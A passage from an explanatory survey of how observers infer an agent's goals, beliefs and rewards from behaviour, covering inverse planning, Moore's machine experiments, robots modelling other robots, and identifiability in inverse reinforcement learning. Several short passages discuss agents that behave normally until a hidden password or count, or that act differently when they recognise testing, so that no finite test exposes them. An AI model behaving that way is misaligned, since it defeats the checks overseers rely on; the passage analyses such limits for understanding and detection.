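Halfway through a trip, the network's top choice of destination was right 36% of the time, and inverse planning with a correct model of how pedestrians walk was right 35% of the time. Picking a place at random would be right 4% of the time, and always naming the pedestrian's most frequent destination was right 12% of the time. Given the complete trip, the network was right 56% of the time and inverse planning 93%. Doering and colleagues explain that the network did worse because it averages over every point on the route, so the last point, which is the destination itself,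 counts for little.

The network was much worse at inferring beliefs. In 76% of cases, it correctly judged whether the pedestrian believed a place was open, but always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, because no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed. A better measure is the F1 score, which rises when the network finds more of the places that the pedestrian believes are closed and falls when it raises false alarms. Always answering "open" scores zero on this measure. The network scored 33%, so it had learned a little about beliefs.

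Some of these beliefs would be hard for any observer to detect. If a pedestrian never wants to go to the library, an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether it thinks the library is closed. Predicting the destination doesn't require accurate estimates of the pedestrian's beliefs either. Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network with no belief component, and its accuracy on destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's.

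The researchers trained their network on the true mental states of simulated pedestrians, which the simulation recorded. Nobody has such a record for real people, and the researchers don't claim that beliefs and preferences can be identified from behaviour alone.

### Choosing from a list

In these accuracy tests, the observer chose from a list of states that always included the right one. Success shows that the listed states lead to different enough behaviour for the observer to tell them apart, at least some of the time. It doesn't show that an agent outside the test has any of those states, because the observer has to choose one whatever the agent is like. The same applies to a classifier that sorts language-model agents into a fixed set of goals.

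Suppose the maze also has an unmarked destination, D, that an agent can reach only by going around the wall. If A, B and D are equally likely beforehand, seeing the agent go around makes D 54% likely and A 40%. An observer who didn't consider D would still be 86% confident in A, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

A longer record of an agent's behaviour may reveal that its true goal is missing from the list of candidates. This is probably the case if even the best goal on the list makes many of the agent's moves improbable. Edwards and colleagues did this kind of check on the mussel data.

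IGERT reports that when viewers of the four-state agents came up with their own categories, the changes of state they saw correlated with the real ones. So people can detect when an agent's internal state has changed without knowing what the possible states are.

However, viewers with no list may see things that aren't there. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked 34 people to watch videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error. One had to clean a room without breaking the furniture, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. Viewers could tell how the learning was going, and correctly thought that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the other one learned faster later. But some described reasoning that the robots weren't doing. One said that the cleaning robot had split the room into quadrants, but its program only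 keeps a table of how good each move is in each square.

Those viewers had already read what the robots' rewards were, so the study didn't test whether people can infer goals. In an earlier round of interviews, nine people watched a similar program learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. One goal they described was to reach the exit as safely as possible, but the program's reward didn't include safety.

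An agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also learns to avoid holes, because falling into one ends the attempt without a reward. An observer who didn't know the reward couldn't tell from this whether avoiding holes is a goal in itself or only a way to reach the exit. The observer could test this by making the holes harmless and letting the agent keep learning. If reaching the exit is its only goal, it should eventually start to cross the holes wherever that is quicker.

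## Closed machines that the observer may test

An observer who can change an agent's surroundings at will, for example by making the holes in the ice harmless, can learn more than one who only watches. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much more for a very simple kind of agent. ("Gedanken-experiment" is German for a thought experiment.)

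Moore's agent is a closed box that is in one of a finite number of states. The observer gives it an input, such as a button press, and the box moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the input. The observer also sees an output, such as a lamp, that depends only on the current state. A table of these rules describes the box completely, so the entries in the table are its settings. The observer may know the table and want to find the box's starting state, or may want to find the table itself.

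### A test that destroys its own evidence

Suppose a box has four states, a lamp, and two buttons.

| State | Lamp | After red | After blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

An observer who knows this table can tell any two of the states apart. D is the only state with the lamp on. Pressing red turns on the lamp from A or C but not from B, and pressing blue turns it on from C but not from A or B.

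Now suppose the lamp is off, and the observer wants to know whether the box is in A, B or C. If the observer presses red and the lamp stays off, the box started in B. If the lamp comes on, the box started in A or C, but it is now in D either way, so pressing more buttons can't show which it was. Starting with blue has the same drawback. If the lamp comes on, the box started in C, but if it stays off, the box started in A or B and is now in C.

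Every experiment has to begin with red or blue, so none works for every starting state. If the box started in A, the observer can never establish this. Moore proved in his first theorem that there are machines like this, where an observer can distinguish any two states but no single experiment is sure to reveal the starting state.

*Finite automata models of quantized systems* explains that Moore was trying to formalise complementarity, the principle in quantum physics that measuring one property of a particle can prevent an observer from measuring another. But the box involves no quantum physics. *Undecidability everywhere?* traces the loss of information to steps that take different states to the same state with the same output, as pressing red does with A and C. It also discusses a "Hänsel und Gretel" strategy, in which markers record the route so that the observer can return the box to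 its starting state and press the other button. However, undoing every step also erases what the first press revealed.

Two identical boxes in the same starting state would solve the problem. The observer presses red on one and blue on the other. Both lamps come on if the boxes started in C, neither does if they started in B, and only the first does if they started in A. *Computational universes* points out that complementarity disappears if the observer can get a fresh copy for each experiment. Getting fresh copies is easy with a saved program, but not with an animal.

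Even with one box, the observer always learns its current state. After red, the box is in D if the lamp is on and A if it is off. After blue, it is in D if the lamp is on and C if it is off. An observer who knows the table can therefore predict everything the box does from then on. Moore proved that an observer can learn the current state of any machine with a known table of $n$ states, provided that every pair of states can be distinguished. This takes at most $n(n-1)/2$ readings of the output, which is six for a machine with four states. In 1957 Anatoly Karatsuba lowered the limit to $(n-1)(n-2)/2 + 1$, which is four here, and showed that some machines need that many. The box above needs only two readings, one before the press and one after.

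### Rivals that survive any test

The observer has a harder job without the table. Suppose the box's owner only ever presses red, and an onlooker sees the lamp go on, off, off, repeatedly. The two "off" states must be different, because pressing red lights the lamp from only one of them, so the onlooker can conclude that the box has at least three states. But the box is cycling through D, B and A, and will never enter C unless somebody presses blue. However long the owner keeps pressing red, a machine with three states fits everything the onlooker sees. An observer who can choose which button to press may discover C.

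Choosing the inputs still doesn't remove all the uncertainty. Moore's second theorem is that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, even experiments on several copies, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original. For example, another box could follow the table above but also count presses, keep its lamp off after the 101st press whatever the table says, and then start counting again. It needs about 400 states, one for each combination of an original state and a count. No experiment of up to 100 presses on a fresh copy can distinguish it from the original.

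*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains why the proof works. The rules an observer works out from a finite record may be the whole table of a small machine or part of the table of a larger one. A finite record can therefore give a lower bound on a machine's number of states, but never an upper bound.

Some rivals cannot be ruled out by any experiment. Suppose the box has two versions of D, both with the lamp on and both leading to B. Red takes A to one version and C to the other. This box has five states, and the version of D it enters depends on whether it came from A or C, but the difference never affects the lamp. It therefore belongs to the same equivalence class as the four-state box. Moore showed that if every state of a machine can be reached from every other, its class contains a single machine with the fewest states, apart from differences in the states' names. An observer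 can learn at most this smallest machine's table from behaviour.

### What a limit on size buys

An observer who knows how many states a box has can identify its table if two conditions hold. Every state must be reachable from every other, because otherwise one press could permanently cut the observer off from part of the table. Every pair of states must also be distinguishable, which rules out duplicates like the two versions of D.

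A limit on the number of states helps because it makes the list of candidates finite. With $n$ states, $m$ buttons and $p$ possible outputs, there are $n^{nm}p^n$ ways to fill in the table. Dividing by $n!$ accounts for tables that differ only in the names of their states. For a box like the one above, this leaves about 44,000 candidates.

The observer also needs to know how many readings it takes to separate two candidates. For two states of the same machine, we can sort all $n$ states into groups whose members give the same first reading, then split the groups by what each possible press would show next, and repeat this for each further reading. If an extra reading doesn't split any group, no later reading will either. There can't be more than $n$ groups, so if two states are distinguishable at all, $n - 1$ readings are enough. Two machines with $n$ states each can be treated as one machine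 with $2n$ states, so $2n - 1$ readings are enough to tell them apart.

The observer can therefore take two candidates, run the experiment that separates them, cross off at least one, and repeat with the others. Moore's limit on the total length is

$$\frac{n^{nm+2}\,p^n}{n!}$$

which is about 700,000 readings for four states, two buttons and a lamp. An observer who knows only that the box has at most four states has to include the smaller tables as well.

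Often far fewer readings will do, but some simple machines need long experiments. For example, a lock with ten buttons that opens only after the right four presses in a row needs just five states. There are 10,000 possible combinations and each press completes at most one of them, so an observer may have to press buttons 10,000 times to find the right one.

The assumed limit on the number of states must also be correct. An observer who wrongly assumes four states and stops after 100 presses could identify the four-state table with complete confidence, even though the box is the one that counts presses. A longer experiment would eventually produce a record that no four-state table fits, but if the box counted to a billion, that would take about a billion presses.

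### A robot that tests another robot

Kyung-Joong Kim and Sung-Bae Cho applied the same idea to simulated robots in *Inference of other's internal neural models from active observation* (2015). One robot, the observer, tries to infer the small neural network that steers another, the actor, towards a light. The network connects the actor's two light sensors, through three hidden neurons, to two outputs that set its speed and steering, and it has 17 settings in all. Kim and Cho produced the network by simulated evolution and stopped the process early, so the actor's route isn't especially efficient.

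The network has no memory, so the same sensor readings always produce the same movement, and there is no hidden state for a test to destroy. But its settings can take any value in a continuous range, so the observer can't eliminate candidates from a finite list. The observer sees the positions of the actor and the light, but not the actor's sensor readings or the direction it is facing.

The observer uses the estimation–exploration algorithm, which Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson developed. A starfish-shaped robot had earlier used it to work out the shape of its own body. In Kim and Cho's version, it works as follows:

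1. The observer records the actor's trajectory from the centre of the arena.
2. In the estimation step, the observer searches for networks that would produce a similar trajectory. It starts with 20 random networks, makes a slightly altered copy of each, keeps the best 20 of the 40, and repeats this for 200 generations. It does the whole search five times and keeps the best network from each.
3. In the exploration step, the observer simulates these five candidates from 100 starting positions and measures how much their trajectories differ.
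4. The observer has the actor start from the position where the candidates disagree most, and records the new trajectory.
5. The observer returns to the estimation step, now looking for networks that fit all the recorded trajectories. It begins with the networks from the previous search instead of random ones.

In the exploration step, the observer looks for cases where the five candidates' predictions differ, because seeing a trajectory they all predict won't help it choose between them. In one run, the predictions were largely the same for trajectories from the centre, where the observer had already seen the actor start, and differed most for those from a corner.

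Kim and Cho measured accuracy by comparing the candidates' predictions with the actor's real trajectories from all 100 positions. They ran each version of the algorithm ten times. The table gives the average and spread of the total error after ten cycles.

| Observer knows the wiring | Keeps earlier networks | Picks starts by disagreement | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 11,336 ± 4,015 |
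| Yes | No | Yes | 10,613 ± 2,292 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9,419 ± 2,902 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7,912 ± 1,913 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 12,772 ± 3,482 |

Keeping earlier networks and choosing starts by disagreement together reduced the error by 30%, a statistically significant difference. The evidence for choosing the starts is weaker. Among observers that kept earlier networks, choosing starts by disagreement reduced the error by 16%, but if the spreads are standard deviations, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Kim and Cho also don't describe how they picked the starts in the other runs, so the comparison may be with random tests or some other kind.

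Knowing the wiring made a bigger difference. Even with both techniques, an observer that had to find both the wiring and the weights had an error 61% higher than one that knew the wiring. It did best when allowed up to 30 neurons, although the actor's network had only seven, counting inputs and outputs.

The error fell over the first five or six trajectories and then mostly levelled off, and the disagreement between the candidates followed the same pattern. Disagreement is a useful sign of error because an observer can measure it without knowing the true network. But low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, since candidates that share a wrong assumption can agree and still be wrong.

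As a practical test, the observer used its inferred network to place the light where it would lure the actor into a trap. With the light 20 units from the actor's starting point, the actor missed the trap by 0.39 units on average, compared with 2.07 when an observer assumed the actor would drive straight to the light. The observer that didn't know the wiring beat the straight-line guess in only a quarter of the directions.

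### The behaviour without the weights

The observer doesn't need to find the actor's actual weights to lure it into a trap. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards a "Theory of Mind" in Simulated Robots*, Kim and Lipson compared an inferred network with the actor's own. The weights differed, but the two networks produced very similar speeds and steering angles for most combinations of sensor readings.

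Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, does not change a network's behaviour. For the neurons that Kim and Lipson used, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so reversing the signs of a hidden neuron's bias and all its connections does not change the behaviour either. With three hidden neurons there are 6 ways to order them and 8 ways to choose the signs, so at least 48 sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, whichever starting position and lamp the observer chooses.

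Real robots were harder to predict. In *Towards a simple Robotic Theory of Mind*, Kim and Lipson recorded the trajectories of small wheeled robots with a motion-capture system, and the observer used a simulator to infer the robots' networks. Over ten trials, the average error in luring the real robot was 26.6, compared with 34.8 for the straight-line guess. The margins of error were 9.3 and 7.7, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

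These observers all judge a candidate by how far its trajectory is from the actor's. That requires a measure of similarity, and a poor one could reward networks for matching the wrong features. Li, Gauci and Groß, in *A Coevolutionary Approach to Learn Animal Behavior Through Controlled Interaction*, avoided choosing one. As *Turing learning* (2016) describes, their method evolves models of the agent alongside classifiers, which are programs that try to distinguish the models from the agent. The classifiers also control the stimulus, so a classifier does well if it finds a stimulus to which the agent and the models respond differently. The agent in their study was simulated and moved along a line. (Researchers who want to recover an agent's rewards also choose its surroundings to be informative.)

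### Agents with more memory than the test

An observer who can choose a machine's inputs still needs to know when to stop testing. Moore's limit provides a stopping point if the observer knows how many states the machine has, but even a small amount of memory in the machine can make that limit useless in practice.

Suppose a box with two buttons follows the four-state table until somebody enters one particular sequence of 40 presses, after which its lamp stops following the table. The box has to store which of the four states it is in and how much of the sequence it has received, which takes fewer than 200 states in total, or eight bits of memory. There are about a trillion sequences of 40 presses, so at one press a second an observer would need about 35,000 years to try them all.

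A box that goes wrong after a trillion presses of any kind needs much more memory, because it has to keep count. It has at least about a trillion states, but 42 bits can store that many. A limit on memory therefore restricts how long a box can wait if it only counts, but does much less to restrict one that waits for a password. (An agent that recognises when someone is testing it could behave differently without counting at all.)

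If the agent's memory is unlimited, no finite test is long enough, because the agent could change its behaviour just after the last press, like the robot that behaves normally until next Tuesday. The observer can exclude this only by looking inside the agent or by assuming something about it, such as that its maker had no reason to build in a counter.

An observer who never stops testing can do slightly better if the box has a finite but unknown number of states and fresh copies are available. The observer tries every sequence of presses, shortest first, and after each one names the smallest machine that fits all the results so far. Eventually the observer will name a machine that behaves exactly like the box and will never have to change the answer again, but the observer will never be able to tell from the results that this has happened.

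## Recovering an agent's rewards from its choices

An observer who wants to know an agent's motivation can look for rewards that would explain its choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, gave methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or step, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the policy and looks for the reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully. They also thought that rewards often describe behaviour more briefly than a policy does. For example, a policy for a large maze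 lists a move for every square, but the reward may just be 1 for reaching the exit.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could work out from a controller's behaviour what it was minimising. They add that a copy of the policy is enough to imitate the agent in its current environment, but predicting what it will do after that environment changes may require knowing its rewards.

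### A reward of zero

Suppose an agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to a new state with known probabilities. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for which rewards fit a policy $\pi$. If $R$ lists the reward for each state, the policy is optimal exactly when

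$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

for every action $a$. The table $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ holds them for an agent that always takes action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of every state. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the policy's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

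A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always passes this test, because no policy would earn more than the agent's own. Watching the agent for longer or in other environments can't rule such a reward out.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward that fits the behaviour and makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This usually avoids the zero reward, but Amin and Singh call it a heuristic. The observer gets a single answer but has no evidence that the agent's own reward has those properties.

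### Potential shaping

Very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, even when an observer rules out constant rewards. For example, an agent in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, can stay where it is or move one square, and the run ends when it enters C. It earns 1 for entering C and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy is to go straight to C, so the value of B is 1 and the value of A is 0.9.

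Now give each square a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and change the reward for every step to

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current}).$$

With potentials of 0, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |

Going from A to C is now worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$, the same as before. At B, the value of going straight to C falls from 1 to −4, that of waiting one step first falls from 0.9 to −4.1, and that of going back to A first falls from 0.81 to −4.19. All three fall by 5, so their order doesn't change and the agent still goes straight to C.

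This works for any choice of potentials. Over a run of $T$ steps through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the new total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[R_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials in between cancel, because each step adds the potential that the next step subtracts. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't affect the agent's choices. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is zero if the final state has zero potential, and approaches zero if the run never ends.

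The condition on the final state matters because if C had a potential of −10, entering it from B would carry a penalty of 13, and the agent would do better to avoid it.

Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that this change, which they called potential shaping, preserves the best policies in every environment. An observer who settled on the new reward for the corridor would think that the agent likes reaching B and is heavily penalised for entering C, and nothing the agent does in the corridor would contradict this.

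### What mistakes reveal

An agent that always acts optimally shows which action is best, but not by how much. In the corridor, for example, the original agent would still go straight to C if it also earned any reward below 0.1 for each step it stayed at B. An agent that sometimes takes a worse action gives the observer more information about its rewards.

Cao and colleagues assume an agent that takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the expected total from taking that action and $\lambda$ is the noise level. (In inverse planning, $\beta$ also set the noise level, but a high $\beta$ meant little noise.) If $\lambda$ is 1 and the agent picks left 73% of the time and right 27%, left must be worth 1 more than right. An optimal agent's choices wouldn't reveal the size of this difference, because it would always go left whether the difference was 1 or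 1,000.

But $Q$ combines the immediate reward with everything the agent expects to earn afterwards, and the choices don't show how much comes from each. For any policy that gives every action some chance, Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick a value $v(s)$ for every state freely, and the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

will produce exactly that policy and those values. Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. Subtracting $\Phi$ from $v$ is the same as potential shaping.

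Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined.

The observer also needs to know the noise level $\lambda$. Doubling both the rewards and the noise doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so without $\lambda$ the observer can learn only the ratio of reward to noise, just as the observer of the $a \times b$ robot could learn only the product.

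Recent work has extended the result without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that the ambiguity comes from the model, so no better estimator will remove it, and describes conventions from econometrics and machine learning that pick out one reward. In the corridor, it would be enough to require that staying put has zero reward, because the new reward for staying at B is −0.5. But the observer has to know already whether staying really has zero reward for the agent.

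Another option is to prefer rewards that are mostly zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same formula for all the rewards that fit, and uses assumptions about sparsity and rank to choose among them. In the corridor, preferring sparsity selects the original reward, because it is nonzero for only one step and any shaped version is nonzero for at least two. This preference would select the wrong reward if the agent cared about several things that happened to cancel out.

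### More than one environment

An observer can often separate immediate from future reward by seeing how the agent behaves when the future matters less to it. Suppose a second agent in the corridor has a discount factor of 0.5. With the original reward, it still goes to C. With the new reward, it stays at B, because going to C gives a reward of $-4$, while staying for ever gives a discounted total of $-0.5/(1 - 0.5) = -1$. The two rewards are equivalent only for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9.

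Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or different transition probabilities, and the observer knows both agents' policies. An observer of the first agent alone can't detect a change to the reward of the form on the left below, and an observer of the second can't detect one of the form on the right:

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma} \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde{w}(s').$$

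The observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if the two sides can be equal for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde{w}$ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent explanation, that identification fails if shaping the reward in each environment can give the same result.

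These conditions are hard to meet because the observer has to know the noise level, both discount factors, and that the agents share a reward. A shared reward is easier to arrange with programs than with animals. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may also be sensitive to error. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, for example, a small mistake in estimating the policies could cause a large mistake in the reward.

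A deadline can sometimes replace the second agent. With one move left, an agent at B in the corridor has no future to consider. With the original reward it goes to C, and with the new one it stays, losing 0.5 instead of 4. Cao and colleagues prove that watching behaviour change as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows what the agent gets at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every state in time, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

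Amin and Singh let the observer redesign the environment. They assume the agent is optimal and its reward depends only on the state it arrives in. They don't count it as a real failure if the observer can't determine the reward's scale or an added constant, since these are only a choice of units, like dollars or cents. They distinguish this representational unidentifiability from experimental unidentifiability, in which the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in the right environment.

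In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at a square y, which it passes through when that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding. In another layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare.

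If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, two kinds of test are enough:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The agent's choice shows which has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
2. For each remaining state, the observer lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes.

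One environment can test many states at once, and each round halves either the number of candidates or the uncertainty about the odds. With 100 states and a target accuracy of 1% of the range, this takes about 20 environments.

Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many versions of Ng and Russell's method was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it got most wrong. Amin and Singh's own method chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it can, much as Kim and Cho's robot chose starting positions where its candidates disagreed.

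Changing the layout helps identify the reward only because Amin and Singh restrict which rewards are candidates. The shaped corridor reward isn't a candidate, because arriving at B earns 4.5 from A but −0.5 from B itself. If rewards can depend on both the start and the end of a step, the potentials cancel in every layout, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ will always behave the same way under the original and shaped rewards. A different discount factor or a deadline would still distinguish them.

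### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains uncertain about an agent's rewards even when the observer has unlimited data from a fixed environment. It covers many kinds of data, and the table gives some of the results.

| What the observer sees | What the observer still can't determine |
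|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisy policy, with the noise level known | Potential shaping, and how reward is split between possible outcomes of one action |
| The exact total reward of every complete run | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
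| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of runs | At least the scale, and rewards for impossible steps |

Usually a person makes the comparisons by looking at two examples and saying which is better. Comparing parts of runs is informative because it separates immediate outcomes from later ones. In the corridor, someone judging by the original reward would prefer the step from B to C over staying at B, while someone judging by the new reward would prefer staying.

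Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are in value to the agent. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and each comparison is repeated many times.

The remaining uncertainty doesn't matter if the observer only wants to compute the best policy for the same environment, because any reward that fits the noisy policy will do. In a new environment, such a reward may give the wrong policy. Suppose a lever leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. The observer can tell that pulling it is worth 0.5 on average, but X and Y could be worth 1 and 0, or −99 and 100. If someone rewires the lever so that it always leads to X, pulling it is worth 1 under the first reward and −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on the outcome of a step, the learned reward can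 be almost anything wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

Two works from 2026 describe aims weaker than finding the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the learned reward transfers to a new environment, even if the observer hasn't fully identified the agent's reward. The goal in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* is to find a reward that preserves a player's best responses to others. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

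### Separating the planner from the reward

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may be losing on purpose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy, and ask whether an observer can infer both the planner and the reward.

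They give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy, so more watching can't help. At least three explanations fit the corridor agent:

- It is rational and earns 1 for entering C.
- It is anti-rational, meaning that it does whatever earns the least, and it loses 1 for entering C.
- It is hard-wired to go to C and has no reward at all.

The hard-wired planner ignores rewards, so it is also compatible with any other reward. In general, for every policy and every reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward.

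Testing the rational agent and the anti-rational one in other environments doesn't distinguish them, because minimising the negative of a reward is the same as maximising the reward. The two reversals cancel, as they did in the Braitenberg vehicle with darkness sensors and inhibiting wires.

All three explanations give the same policy, so which one is correct makes no difference to prediction. It does matter to someone who wants to help the agent, because a helper who believed the second explanation would try to keep the agent away from C. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, when nothing is known about the reward, any policy the helper follows could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

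The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy. Any explanation that fits therefore contains the policy, and can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Turning a policy into a hard-wired planner takes only a few extra lines of code. So for any planner $p$ and reward $R$ that fit the policy $\pi$,
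$$K(\text{hard-wired to } \pi,\ 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$
where $c$ is a small constant.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$.

The hard-wired explanation may be short, even though it has to specify what the agent does in every state. The shortest way to produce that list of actions may be to run a rational planner on a reward and label the result as hard-wired, which adds almost nothing to the length.

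A preference for simplicity therefore can't pick out the intended explanation, even for a rational agent. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann think it would favour the wrong one. A sensible account of a person's planner has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may change their minds when the questions come in a different order. The description has to include all this in addition to the policy.

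This last step is a conjecture, and the first three depend on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the intended explanation could be the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write. However, there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable".

One reply is that people's biases may be sensible ways of using limited time and brainpower, which would make people rational. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that working this out in practice looks extremely difficult. It may also require assuming that people's goals roughly match evolution's, which they say is certainly wrong.

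Another reply is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. The agreement suggests that a fairly small set of assumptions might be enough to infer preferences, though it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

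An observer could also require the same planner to explain many agents with different rewards. That would exclude the hard-wired planner, which gives every agent the same policy. It wouldn't exclude the anti-rational planner, which would still fit if the observer reversed every agent's reward.

So the result is mainly a reason to state the assumption, not to give up. An observer who assumes that the agent is noisily rational can use the theorems of Cao and colleagues, but will get a wrong answer if the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting from noisy rationality and then adjusting the planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

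### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even an observer who knows both the reward and the planner may not know what the agent believes. This was the problem with the AI system that had to choose a treatment for patients after a second drug had fixed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the system's past behaviour rules out a choice.

The agent is assumed to choose as if guided by a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and to pick the decision with the highest expected score. The score $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, and the observer can see it. The agent is also assumed to be "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision in the familiar environment.

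Now something sets a variable $Z$, such as blood pressure, to a fixed value $z$. Write $c$ for what the agent knows about the case. Among the observed cases in which the agent took decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the share with both $c$ and $z$, let $u_d$ be the share in which $Z$ had some other value, and let $E_d$ be the average score in the cases with both $c$ and $z$. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if, for some other decision $d$,

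$$\frac{q_d\,E_d}{q_d + u_d} \;-\; \frac{q_{d^*}E_{d^*} + u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*} + u_{d^*}} > 0.$$

Given everything the observer has seen, the first fraction is the lowest score the agent could expect from $d$, and the second is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If the first is greater than the second, the agent won't choose $d^*$. Otherwise, some world model fits all the observations and makes $d^*$ at least as good as $d$.

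The medical example has no extra information $c$, so both denominators equal 1. Forty per cent of ordinary patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. The agent could therefore believe that treatment 1 will succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%.

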